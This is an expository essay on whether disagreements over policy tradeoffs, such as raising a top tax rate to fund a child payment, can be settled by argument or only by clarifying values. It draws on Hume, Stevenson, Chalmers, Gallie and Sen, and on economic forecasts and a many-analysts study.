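# Whether moral and political disagreements over tradeoffs can be settled by argument or only by clarifying values

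## The parts of a disagreement about a tradeoff

A tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another, or in which helping some people leaves others worse off. Governments make such choices whenever they set a tax or divide a budget, and people with the same information often disagree about what to choose. Some philosophers and economists hold that a question like how heavily to tax the rich has a correct answer, which evidence and argument could reveal. Others hold that once everyone agrees on the facts, people can only clarify their values, which means making explicit the standards and weights each side uses without arguing that either side should change them.

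Suppose a government proposes to raise the top rate of income tax from 40 to 45 percent and spend the revenue on a monthly payment to families with children. One citizen, Ruth, supports the proposal, and another, Martin, opposes it.

Ruth and Martin may be disagreeing about any of several things. Each relies on a forecast of how much money the change would raise, whether high earners would work less or report less income, and what the payment would do for the children. Each also relies on a standard for judging which outcomes are better. Ruth might judge by how well people's lives go, and Martin by whether people keep what they have earned. Most standards also need weights to rank outcomes, since someone who cares how well lives go must still decide how much a gain to a poor family counts against a loss to a surgeon. The last part is the inference from forecast, standard and weights to the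 verdict that the government should or should not act. The standard and the weights are value judgements, which are claims about what is good, fair or worth doing rather than about what is or will be the case.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers makes the division concrete. Suppose Ruth expects that for every dollar the change costs high earners, families will receive 80 cents, because some high earners will respond by earning or reporting less. Suppose she also counts a dollar in those families' hands as worth 1.5 times a dollar in a high earner's. Each dollar of cost then buys 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 dollars' worth of good, and she supports the change. Martin could oppose her in at least four ways:

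- He could share her weight of 1.5 but expect only 60 cents to arrive. That gives 0.9, a net loss.
- He could accept the 80 cents and set the weight at 1.1, which gives 0.88.
- He could refuse to do the sum, because on his standard people have a right to their earnings and the state may not trade one person's loss against another's gain.
- He could grant Ruth every number and dispute the inference. A figure of 1.2 shows that the change beats doing nothing. It does not show that the payment beats spending the same revenue on schools.

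Martin votes no in all four cases, so a pollster could not tell them apart. But a better estimate of how high earners respond to tax might change his vote in the case where he expects 60 cents, while it would not in the case where he refuses to do the calculation.

### Why facts alone do not give a verdict

People often argue as though a forecast were enough to justify a policy: the payment will lift many children out of poverty, so the government ought to raise the tax. The Scottish philosopher David Hume objected to this kind of inference in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He wrote that every system of morality he had met switched without notice from sentences joined by "is" and "is not" to sentences joined by "ought" and "ought not". The "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wrote, and it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable"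 that anyone could deduce it from others that were entirely different. He was attacking philosophers who thought that reason could demonstrate morality with the certainty of geometry.

Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), explains the remark by the logic of Hume's day, in which the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that the premises lack. If "ought" appears in the conclusion but not in the premises, the argument needs another premise. Ruth can add that a government ought to reduce child poverty when the cost to others is small enough. Her argument is then valid, but the new premise is a value judgement, and Martin may reject it.

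Ruth could try to settle the disagreement with a definition. If "better policy" just meant "policy that leaves people happier in total", everyone could tell from a forecast of happiness which policy was better. Pigden thinks that Hume left room for moves of this kind. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logical form alone, but it does once we add what "bachelor" means, and Hume himself defined virtue by the approval it gives a spectator. But the definition helps Ruth very little, because Martin will deny that "better" means this, and they will still be disagreeing about standards when they argue about the word.

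Scholars still dispute what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises. Some interpreters think he meant instead that people need feeling as well as reasoning to first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. They point out that Hume often draws moral conclusions from facts about how observers respond to a person's character.

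Whatever he meant, the unqualified logical principle is false, as the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960. A true sentence stays true when someone adds an "or" and a second claim to it. So "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails the longer sentence we get by adding "or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" to the end of it. If that either-or sentence is a moral one, then a moral conclusion follows from a fact. If it is not, then combining it with the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England gives two non-moral premises that entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

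Logicians have since repaired the principle. Pigden's (2025) review of the philosopher Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* describes several repairs, including his own. He notes that the "ought" clause in Prior's first argument could be replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" without affecting the argument's validity. Russell's repair tests whether a sentence can go from true to false when the facts stay fixed but different possible worlds count as ideal. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" can change in this way, but "Tea-drinking is common in England" cannot. Russell proved that premises which cannot change in this way never entail a conclusion that can, with an exception for trivial cases like Prior's.

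Her proof also shows that the gap between "is" and "ought" is one of several similar gaps. Claims about the past do not entail claims about the future, and claims about particular cases do not entail universal ones, for essentially the same reason. Nobody infers from this that statements about the future are neither true nor false, so Pigden argues that the gap between "is" and "ought" does not support the idea that value judgements are neither true nor false. The logic establishes only that Ruth needs a value premise. Her premise might still be true, and she might still have good reasons for it.

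### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Hume thought that facts could change what people want. He held that reason influences conduct in two ways: by informing people of something that stirs their feelings, or by showing them how to get what they already want. Ruth may have started to care about the payment when she learned that children on her street go to school hungry, and she may care less about it if she learns that the money would not reach them.

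The American philosopher Charles Stevenson based his account of moral argument on a similar division in *Facts and Values* (1963), a collection whose opening essay dates from 1941. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs are incompatible and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours, or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Two friends who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they describe each restaurant the same way.

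In one of Stevenson's examples, A believes that most voters will favour a tax and B believes that they will not. Their dispute is *about* the voters' attitudes, but it is a disagreement in belief, and A and B might both favour the tax themselves.

Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Stevenson's main example is a union that says wages ought to rise and a company that says they ought not. The two sides may hold different beliefs about the cost of living or what the company can afford. But Stevenson argued that the disagreement in attitude dominates, partly because it determines which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. By the same reasoning, a table of old tax rates matters to Ruth and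 Martin only if it is likely to change the attitude of one of them, perhaps by suggesting how high earners react.

Attitudes also determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor higher wages while still disputing the union's figures on living costs, the union will stop arguing about the figures. If the two agree on every fact but still differ over wages, neither will feel that the matter is settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration, or give up on a peaceful solution.

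Richard Brandt, a colleague of Stevenson's, objected to the point about relevance, according to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. A man might turn against socialized medicine because approving of it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, yet most people would call that reason irrelevant to whether socialized medicine is a good idea. Stevenson replied that to call a reason irrelevant in this sense is to claim that it *ought* not to influence the man, which is another value judgement, and that he aimed only to describe how moral arguments go. The reply seems fair, but it means Ruth and Martin can also disagree about which considerations should count. For example, Ruth may think that Martin's own tax bill shouldn't count.

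The two kinds of disagreement can occur separately. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes medical researchers who want to cure the same disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. It then describes researchers who agree that each of two treatments may cure its own disease but disagree about which disease should get their limited money. Resolving the first dispute requires laboratory evidence on whether the treatment works, while both sides in the second already accept the evidence about their treatments.

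Stevenson left open how often agreement about the facts would bring agreement in attitude. Attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after coming to believe that it burns. But he thought it at least logically possible for two people to know the complete scientific truth, make no error of reasoning, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. He nevertheless recommended assuming, as a working rule, that agreement about the facts would bring agreement in attitude, because people who assume this keep looking for the factual differences between them.

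Ruth and Martin's forecasts are clearly matters of belief, and either of them can check an inference for mistakes. The standards and weights are harder to classify. Stevenson thought that disputes over them were centrally disagreements in attitude, and expressivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes or plans and don't primarily describe facts, have followed him. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels, treat disputes over standards as conflicts of belief too. Folke Tersman observes in *Moral Disagreement* (2021) that both camps can accept that moral disagreements typically come with clashing desires and often grow out of conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts. One can therefore use Stevenson's distinction to sort out an argument without accepting his theory of what moral claims are.

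### Three senses of "settled"

When Stevenson writes of an argument being settled, he mostly means that the attitudes have stopped clashing. People also use the word to mean that a correct answer exists, whether or not anyone knows it; that ideally informed and careful reasoners would agree on an answer; or that the actual people in the dispute come to agree. David Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* similarly separates doubt about whether political questions have correct answers at all from doubt about whether the public would be any good at finding them if they do.

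A question can have a correct answer that nobody accepts. Suppose the tax change would deliver 70 cents to families for each dollar it cost high earners. Ruth says 80 and Martin says 60, so both are wrong. If the moral realists are right, Ruth's weight of 1.5 and Martin's of 1.1 could both be wrong too.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose Ruth persuades Martin to accept her forecast of 80 cents, and they compromise on a weight of 1.3. The weighted value is then 1.04, so both support the change. But the true figure is 70 cents, which gives 0.91, so by their shared standard they should oppose it. Showing that they are mistaken doesn't require a theory of moral truth.

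Whether ideal reasoners would agree is a separate question from whether a correct answer exists. They might agree only because they share a human temperament, even if no answer is correct. Or there might be a correct answer that no available evidence could reveal. Tersman calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers can hope for. A long-running quarrel is poor evidence that a disagreement is radical. Ruth and Martin may have argued for years because they lack information, or because their interests differ, since one pays the top rate of tax and the other has four children.

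### Two rival positions and one between them

On one view, whether to raise the tax has a correct answer, and argument is a way to find it. Its supporters do not expect the answer to be obvious or the public to agree on it soon. They can attribute much moral disagreement to causes such as missing evidence and bias, which also produce errors in other fields, and to self-interest, which interferes more in ethics than in most sciences. Tersman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it was too early to draw conclusions from moral philosophers' failure to agree, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. If this view is right, Martin's weight of 1.1 may be a mistake, much as his forecast of 60 cents was, and Ruth can try to show him why.

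The opposing view is that argument can settle nothing more once Ruth and Martin agree on the forecast and have checked their inferences. If Ruth then chooses a weight of 1.5 and Martin chooses 1.1, each can state the number and see what follows from it, but any further attempt to persuade the other is pressure. The economist Lionel Robbins took this view when he denied that values can be argued about. Its supporters consider it honest because it stops either side from presenting a preference as a finding, and people who know exactly where they differ may reach a bargain sooner. The view is compatible with value judgements being true, since someone could hold that a right weight exists but that Ruth and Martin cannot discover it.

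An intermediate view is that argument can change some values but not others. Martin's low weight may rest on a belief that parents would waste the money, in which case evidence about how families spend it bears on the weight as well as the forecast. He might also give up his principle about earnings if he saw what it implies for inherited wealth. But he may hold other values that he would keep whatever the facts were and however many cases Ruth put to him. Neither of them can easily tell beforehand which kind of value is at issue. As Stevenson remarked, people starting an argument about values usually do not know whether agreeing on the facts will bring them to agree in attitude.

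## What people mean when they call a policy better

Ruth and Martin can accept the same forecast and still disagree about which policy is better, because they judge by different standards. Suppose a country of three people must choose among three policies, and everyone accepts the forecast of each person's yearly income after taxes and benefits. The figures, in thousands of dollars, are invented.

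| Policy | Poor person | Middle person | Rich person | Total | Median | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 130 | 200 | 50 | 11.78 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 100 | 180 | 50 | 11.92 |
| C | 25 | 60 | 105 | 190 | 60 | 11.97 |

Switching from any of these policies to any other costs somebody money. Someone who judges policies by total income will choose A. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will choose B, where the poor person gets 30. Someone who judges by the median, the income of the person in the middle, will choose C. C would also win a majority vote against either A or B if each person voted for the policy that gave them the higher income.

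The last column takes the logarithm of each income before adding, so a given percentage rise counts the same whoever gets it. A rise from 20 to 25, for example, counts as much as one from 104 to 130. Economists often use a sum like this as a rough measure of total well-being, on the assumption that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. C has the highest total on this measure, so two people who both want the largest total can choose different policies, A if they add up dollars and C if they add up well-being measured this way. B would rank highest under a formula that gives even more weight to low incomes.

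Someone who cares about equality will also choose B, where the rich person gets 3.3 times as much as the poor person, compared with 4.2 times in C and 6.5 times in A. But caring about equality and giving priority to the worst off can lead to different judgments. Suppose the government under B took another 20 from the rich person and burned it. Incomes would be more equal, but the poor person would be no better off. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to count that as an improvement in at least one respect, while someone who cares only about the worst off has no reason to want it.

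The philosopher John Rawls made priority to the worst off famous by arguing that, once basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure, inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009) objects that Rawls chose one impartial formula among many without convincingly ruling out the others. Even people who set aside their own interests can disagree, for example, about how much weight to give to equality and how much to the total.

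### Standards that look at how incomes arose

Some standards can't be applied to the table because they depend on how people got their money. The rich person's 130 under policy A would look the same whether it was a surgeon's pay for working nights, an inheritance, or the proceeds of defrauding the poor person.

Someone who judges by desert asks whether a person's effort or contribution merits the income, while someone who judges by entitlement asks whether the person came by it legitimately, through work, trade or gift. An heir may be entitled to a fortune he did nothing to deserve, and a nurse may deserve more than the wage she agreed to without being entitled to more.

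Martin's view that people have a right to keep what they have earned is a claim about entitlement, so he could reasonably refuse to rank A, B and C until he knows where the money came from.

### Dropping the disputed word

Ruth says policy B is better, and Martin says policy A is better. If Ruth means that the worst off have more under B, and Martin means that total income is higher under A, both are right. They may therefore seem to be answering different questions.

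David Chalmers offers a test for this in *Verbal Disputes*. Roughly, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what some word means. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man's friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. They agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but is never behind it, so once they distinguish the two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

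To apply the test, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two subscripted terms, one for each definition, and asking whether the parties disagree about anything stated in those terms.

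Suppose the child benefit pays a family 3,000 dollars a year, and one parent responds by working fewer hours and giving up 5,000 dollars in wages. Ruth says the family is better off, and Martin says it is worse off. If they drop those phrases, they agree that the family has 2,000 dollars less and more time together. If that is all they wanted to know, the dispute was verbal and they can stop. But they may still disagree about whether the government should count this family as a success or a failure of the policy, and that disagreement doesn't depend on what "better off" means.

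"Fair share" also has more than one meaning. According to Equitable Growth's *How U.S. tax policies have fueled right-wing populism*, each income group's share of all American taxes is about equal to its share of all income. High earners therefore pay roughly their fair share if the phrase means a share of taxes equal to one's share of income. But most Americans who are not rich want high earners to pay a higher percentage of their income than other people do, according to Equitable Growth, and if that is what "fair share" means, high earners pay only a little more than an equal percentage, if any. Two people could agree on both findings and still disagree about whether to raise the top rate, so their dispute is not wholly about the phrase.

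Pollsters have used "fair share" in yet another sense. In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of American adults said they paid more than their fair share in taxes "considering what they get from the federal government", up from 51 percent in 2019 (*Growing share of Americans say they pay more than their fair share*, 2026). That wording encourages people to compare their taxes with the benefits they receive rather than with what others pay.

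Tuccille (2026), writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complains that politicians like terms such as "fair share" because they "mean whatever the speaker wants". He quotes another Pew poll, from April 2026, in which 61 percent said it bothered them a lot that some wealthy people don't pay their fair share. His complaint has some force against polls like this one because, as Chalmers points out, an ambiguous word can also produce merely verbal agreement. Some of the 61 percent may want the wealthy to stop avoiding taxes at present rates, and others may want higher rates.

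The test gives a less clear result for "better" itself. If Ruth can't use the word, she can say that the government *should* choose B, and if she can't use "should", she can say that B is the *right* choice. Once she and Martin give up all such words, they have no sentence left to disagree about, because they agree on all the numbers in the table. By the simplest version of the test, they were arguing only about words.

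Chalmers does not accept this conclusion. He thinks people in a moral dispute can still disagree after they have run out of other words for what they disagree about, and he calls such disputes "bedrock". He rests this largely on intuition, and he grants that the test cannot distinguish a bedrock dispute from an empty one. But we can tell in another way that Ruth and Martin's dispute isn't empty, because Ruth will vote for B and Martin for A, and they can't both get their way. The people arguing about the squirrel have no such conflict. Stevenson called this kind of conflict a disagreement in attitude, and it is real even if neither Ruth nor Martin has made a mistake.

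Two people judging whether a policy is better might be answering different questions. Gunnar Björnsson's *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* compares two pairs of people. If two people each multiply 936 by 724 and get the same answer, either both have succeeded or both have failed. But if two hungry people each ask whether a vending machine contains anything tasty, one can answer yes and the other no, and both can be right, because each is asking about their own taste.

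Björnsson thinks that when people differ over what ultimately gives rise to obligations, this is some evidence that their moral judgements are more like the vending machine case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ruth and Martin might, for example, both be trying to work out which principles would survive careful reflection. They would then be asking the same question despite now giving different answers. But people may also differ about what careful reflection involves, and Björnsson sees little positive reason so far to think that everyone is asking the same question.

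### Arguing about which standard a word should carry

Ruth and Martin can have a real disagreement even if they mean different things by "better". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) describes two cooks who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree on how it tastes, and each may be right by their own threshold for "spicy". But each is also pressing the other to adopt that threshold, and the outcome matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice.

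Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to argue about how they should use it. Another of their examples is deciding who counts as "rich" for tax purposes. Ruth and Martin both know that the third person in the table gets 100 under policy B. If a new tax will fall on "the rich", then arguing about whether this person is rich is a way of arguing about who should pay it.

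The stakes are higher in their example of torture. One speaker follows the United Nations and uses "torture" for any severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and uses it only for pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment. The first can say that waterboarding is torture and the second that it isn't, and both can be right by their own definitions. But in a debate about how to treat prisoners, the second speaker also conveys that waterboarding is acceptable, which is well worth disputing.

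Someone who says that high earners already pay their fair share may be describing taxes and recommending a standard for them at the same time. If they mean a proportional share, the description is roughly true of the United States, and the standard they are recommending is proportionality. People can also negotiate over what "better off" means. If the government promises to compensate any family that its reform leaves worse off, a family that ends up with less money and more time has a reason to care how the term is defined.

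Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, Ruth and Martin could disagree about a 45 percent rate without disputing any word, and two editors with the same values could negotiate over whether "data" is plural. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that many disputes about values could be negotiations over a word, so a real disagreement doesn't prove that the two sides share a meaning. But their account doesn't establish which standard "fair share" ought to carry, and Ruth and Martin need reasons about taxation to decide that.

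### Words that people never stop arguing about

The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) why some of these arguments never end. He imagined a game like skittles with no scores or judges, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy and another for spin, and each has loyal supporters who call it the true champions.

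In Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement with several parts, but they rank the importance of those parts differently. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Each side knows that others rank the parts differently, and uses the word to argue against them.

Gallie recognised that those conditions would also fit a word that people were merely confused about, so he added two more. All sides must trace their use of the word to an example whose authority they all accept, as the teams might all be imitating one great team of the past. Their rivalry must also plausibly help to maintain or develop what was good in that example.

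"Fair share" meets most of these conditions, but the shared example isn't obvious. It might be something like friends splitting the bill after a meal. Some would divide it equally, some by what each person ate, and some would let the student pay less. If people do share an example like this, Tuccille exaggerates, since nobody could use "fair share" to defend a tax on left-handed people. If they don't, it would be clearer to give each meaning its own name. "Better off" seems a weaker candidate because, although people rank money, health and free time differently, they lose little by reporting each one separately.

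Gallie did not think that endless arguments were irrational. In his example, a brilliant display by the fast bowlers might win over a wavering supporter of another team by showing more clearly what was good in the play that everyone admires. More committed supporters would be impressed without changing sides. Similarly, someone might have always thought it fair for everyone to pay the same percentage in tax because that seemed to be an equal sacrifice. They might waver on noticing that paying ten percent means giving up some meals for a poor person and a holiday for a rich one. The change of mind would be reasonable, given that they already cared about equal sacrifice. Gallie conceded that logic does not explain why some supporters prefer speed and others accuracy.

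He took social justice as one of his real examples. He found that people use the term mainly in two ways, to mean giving people what they merit or cooperating so that everyone has what a worthwhile life requires. He associated the first use with liberals and the second with socialists, but thought that any serious morality contains both. For example, adults encourage children to show what they can do and also to help the family.

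### Three children and a flute

In Sen's best-known example, three children are quarrelling over a flute. Anne says she should have it because she is the only one who can play it, Bob because he is poor and has no other toys, and Carla because she spent months making it. None of them denies what the others say about themselves.

An economic egalitarian would tend to give the flute to Bob. A libertarian would give it to Carla, and so might a Marxist who believes people have a right to the fruits of their labour. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would find the choice harder. Anne would probably get the most pleasure from the flute, but Bob has so little that he might gain more, and people may make fewer flutes if they can't keep them.

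Someone has to give the flute to one of the children, and the three arguments appeal to different principles for deciding who gets what. The children agree that having the flute would make any of them better off, and their quarrel doesn't depend on an ambiguous word.

Sen concludes that we may be unable to say, without being arbitrary, which claim must always prevail. *The Idea of Justice* (2010), a review of his book of the same name in *Ethics & International Affairs*, goes further and interprets his point as being that there is sometimes more than one right answer. The example does not establish this stronger claim. Sen introduces the children one at a time and notes that each would have a strong case if we had heard nothing else. This is good evidence that skill, need and work all matter, but it leaves open whether one of them matters more once we have heard all three.

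### What a definition can end

A definition can end a dispute when, as with the squirrel, the parties agree about everything else and nothing further depends on the word.

Even after people agree to distinguish the word's senses, they will still want to know which sense should apply when a law, a promise or a reputation depends on the word. Chalmers treats this as a substantive question whose answer may depend on people's purposes and values.

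Suppose parliament passes a law that defines a "fair share" of taxes as a share equal to one's share of income. Martin can now point out that high earners pay their fair share. Ruth can accept the definition and reply that people who can easily afford it ought to pay more than their fair share. They still disagree about whether to raise the top rate to 45 percent. Matthew Weinzierl's short essay *The Roots of Our Tax Debates* (2013) traces American budget fights to deeply held and often contradictory beliefs about why governments tax at all, and parliament's definition does not change those beliefs.

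## What forecasts of a policy's effects can settle

Suppose a fourth policy, D, were added to the table. Ruth and Martin could reject it without agreeing on what "better" means. Under D the poor person gets 18, the middle person 48 and the rich person 120. Policy A gives them 20, 50 and 130, so each of them has less money under D. D also has a lower total, median and sum of logarithms. It is less equal by the ratio used earlier, since the rich person gets 6.7 times as much as the poor person under D and 6.5 times as much under A.

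A forecast is enough to settle a choice between two policies when one of them is better by every standard the parties hold. Someone who measured inequality by the gap in dollars would see an advantage in D, where the gap is 102, compared with 110 under A. But that doesn't affect Ruth and Martin's choice if neither of them measures inequality that way. Rejecting D still doesn't help them choose among A, B and C.

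A forecast can settle a disagreement even when the policy would leave some people worse off. With her weight of 1.5, Ruth will support the tax change if more than 67 cents of each dollar it costs high earners reaches families (1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67). With his weight of 1.1, Martin will support it if more than 91 cents does. They would both vote yes if they expected 95 cents to reach families and no if they expected 60, without either changing their weight. Between 67 and 91 cents, Ruth would vote yes and Martin no, even with a perfect forecast.

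If Martin instead opposes the change because he believes people have a right to their earnings, no forecast would lead him to support it. A low enough figure would still turn Ruth against the change, and the two would then vote the same way.

### Why few disputes end this way

Policies like D rarely reach public debate, because nobody has much reason to campaign for them. The proposals people do debate usually help some people at the expense of others. The forecasts are also uncertain. If the best estimate for Ruth and Martin's tax change were 80 cents, give or take 15, the true figure could be low enough for both to oppose it, high enough for both to support it, or anywhere in between.

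One reason for the uncertainty is that a country has no control group. In July 2025 the US Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made permanent the lower income tax rates from 2017. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) credits the 2017 cuts with a "successful legacy". To check this, an economist would want to compare the United States after 2017 with the same country without the tax cuts. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cuts, so economists have to estimate it, and their estimates can be wrong too.

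The 2025 law will be just as hard to judge. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects the law to raise growth in 2026, but it also expects higher tariffs and stricter immigration enforcement to offset part of the gain. If growth is poor, the law's supporters can blame the tariffs and its opponents can blame the law.

Many effects also take a long time to appear. A child benefit might change how much its recipients earn as adults, but by the time anyone can measure that, the schools and the job market will have changed. The Tax Policy Center's *On what do economists agree and disagree about the effects of taxes* gives a similar reason for doubting that more data will show precisely how strongly people respond to taxes, because the economy has probably changed enough to make its past an imperfect guide.

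Even short-run effects are uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) estimates how much the economy's output rises over a year when a policy adds one dollar to demand. The central estimate is $1.15, with a low estimate of $0.38 and a high estimate of $1.90.

### Rival models of one tax cut

Congress also gets forecasts from the Joint Committee on Taxation. Before the 2025 law passed, both offices estimated the effects of simply making the 2017 tax cuts for individuals permanent. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, the Joint Committee put the lost revenue at $3.4 trillion over ten years and expected extra growth to bring back $372 billion of it, or about 11 percent. The Budget Office was less optimistic and found that "crowding out" would largely cancel the benefit to growth, according to the Tax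 Foundation, another research group. Crowding out happens when the government borrows money that savers would otherwise have lent to businesses.

The Joint Committee averages the results of three models of its own. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that people in the oldest model expect today's wages and returns on savings to continue, while people in the other two plan ahead. The models can differ even on the direction of an effect. Brookings reports that for 2030 to 2034, two of them showed the extension causing large increases in investment, and the third showed small decreases.

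William McBride, the Tax Foundation's chief economist, describes another difference between the models. The 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. In one model, taxpayers had expected them to expire, so extending them comes as a surprise and people work more. In the other two, taxpayers had partly expected the extension, so it has less effect. McBride's *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom* reports that in the first model, an early version of the 2025 bill made the economy about 0.7 percent larger on average over ten years, while the average of all three models was 0.4 percent. Tax returns don't record what people expected, so it is hard to tell which model is closer to the truth.

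Estimates of the whole bill varied more widely. The president's Council of Economic Advisers expected it to make the economy 2.4 to 2.7 percent larger by 2034. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected a gain of 0.4 percent, and the Budget Lab at Yale expected a loss of 0.1 percent. The Council assessed the Senate's version and the other two assessed the House's, but McBride thinks the Council also made mistakes, such as leaving out many of the bill's tax increases and not counting the spending cuts when estimating its stimulus effect. Economists can correct omissions like these whatever their politics. They could also criticise McBride's group, whose model does not account for crowding out.

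The forecasts did settle whether the law would pay for itself. Even the Council expected the bill to add 1.1 trillion dollars to deficits over ten years. After the law passed, Brookings (2026) reported that independent estimates of its ten-year cost ranged from 3.7 to 5.1 trillion dollars, before allowing for effects on growth. Anyone who supported the law only because they thought it would pay for itself had a good reason to change their mind.

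Ruth and Martin's proposal avoids part of this dispute because it spends only what it raises. The government doesn't need to borrow to fund it, so crowding out matters much less. They would still need to know how strongly high earners respond to the tax, which economists measure by the elasticity of taxable income.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Economists with different models often also use different data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers given the same data would agree. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received immigration figures and survey answers collected in 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. Each team had to submit a plan before running its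 analysis. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

The teams ran 1,253 statistical models that produced estimates. About 58 percent of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25 percent were negative, as the claim predicts, and 17 percent were positive. The teams also had to state their conclusions, and some gave separate ones for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all. In 54 of these, the teams rejected the claim, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said that it couldn't be tested with the data.

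To explain the differences, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices and characteristics that several teams shared, including statistical methods, expertise and prior beliefs. These factors left about 95 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. They concluded that many tiny decisions, which researchers may not notice making, can add up to different answers.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, object that the teams' answers were not very different. Ninety percent of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, a tiny change in support. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even an effect that small can be statistically significant, so one team could find a significant effect while another with almost the same estimate did not. The sociologist Per Engzell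 (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, adds that the teams were not all testing the same thing. He counts at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, and notes that much of the variation was between models run by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, respond that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best possible test.

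Mathur and colleagues' objection seems arithmetically right to me, but the teams did draw opposite conclusions, and the public often hears only those.

A citizen who compared the estimates would have learned that the effect was probably close to zero, whichever team produced them. Similarly, estimates ranging from 70 to 85 cents would not change Ruth's or Martin's vote, but estimates in a narrower range around 91 cents could change Martin's.

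### Whether researchers find what they hope to find

Before seeing any results, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers to classify 71 of the teams: 31 as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. On average, the pro-immigration teams estimated that immigration slightly raised support for social policies, while the anti-immigration teams estimated that it slightly lowered support.

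The raw difference was small, at 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for things like the teams' experience and academic disciplines. A difference of 0.085 is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. They traced about two-thirds of the adjusted difference to combinations of five choices, such as whether to count the immigrants already in a country or those arriving, and whether to include every country. Other researchers in the project graded descriptions of the models without knowing whose they were, and gave the moderate teams the highest marks on average.

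Borjas and Breznau say the earlier study found no effect of ideology because it compared teams after adjusting for their choices of method. If ideology affects the results through those choices, the adjustment hides its effect. They acknowledge that nine teams is a small number and that the experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias.

Borjas and Breznau's finding of ideological bias may not hold. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes Auspurg and Brüderl as finding no significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they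 tried. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

The effect is weak evidence of bias, whoever is right about the coding, because it depends so much on how one adjusts for four teams' disciplines. The experiment is also weak evidence that researchers are unbiased, since with only nine anti-immigration teams it could easily miss a real effect.

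### Forecasts that people do not believe

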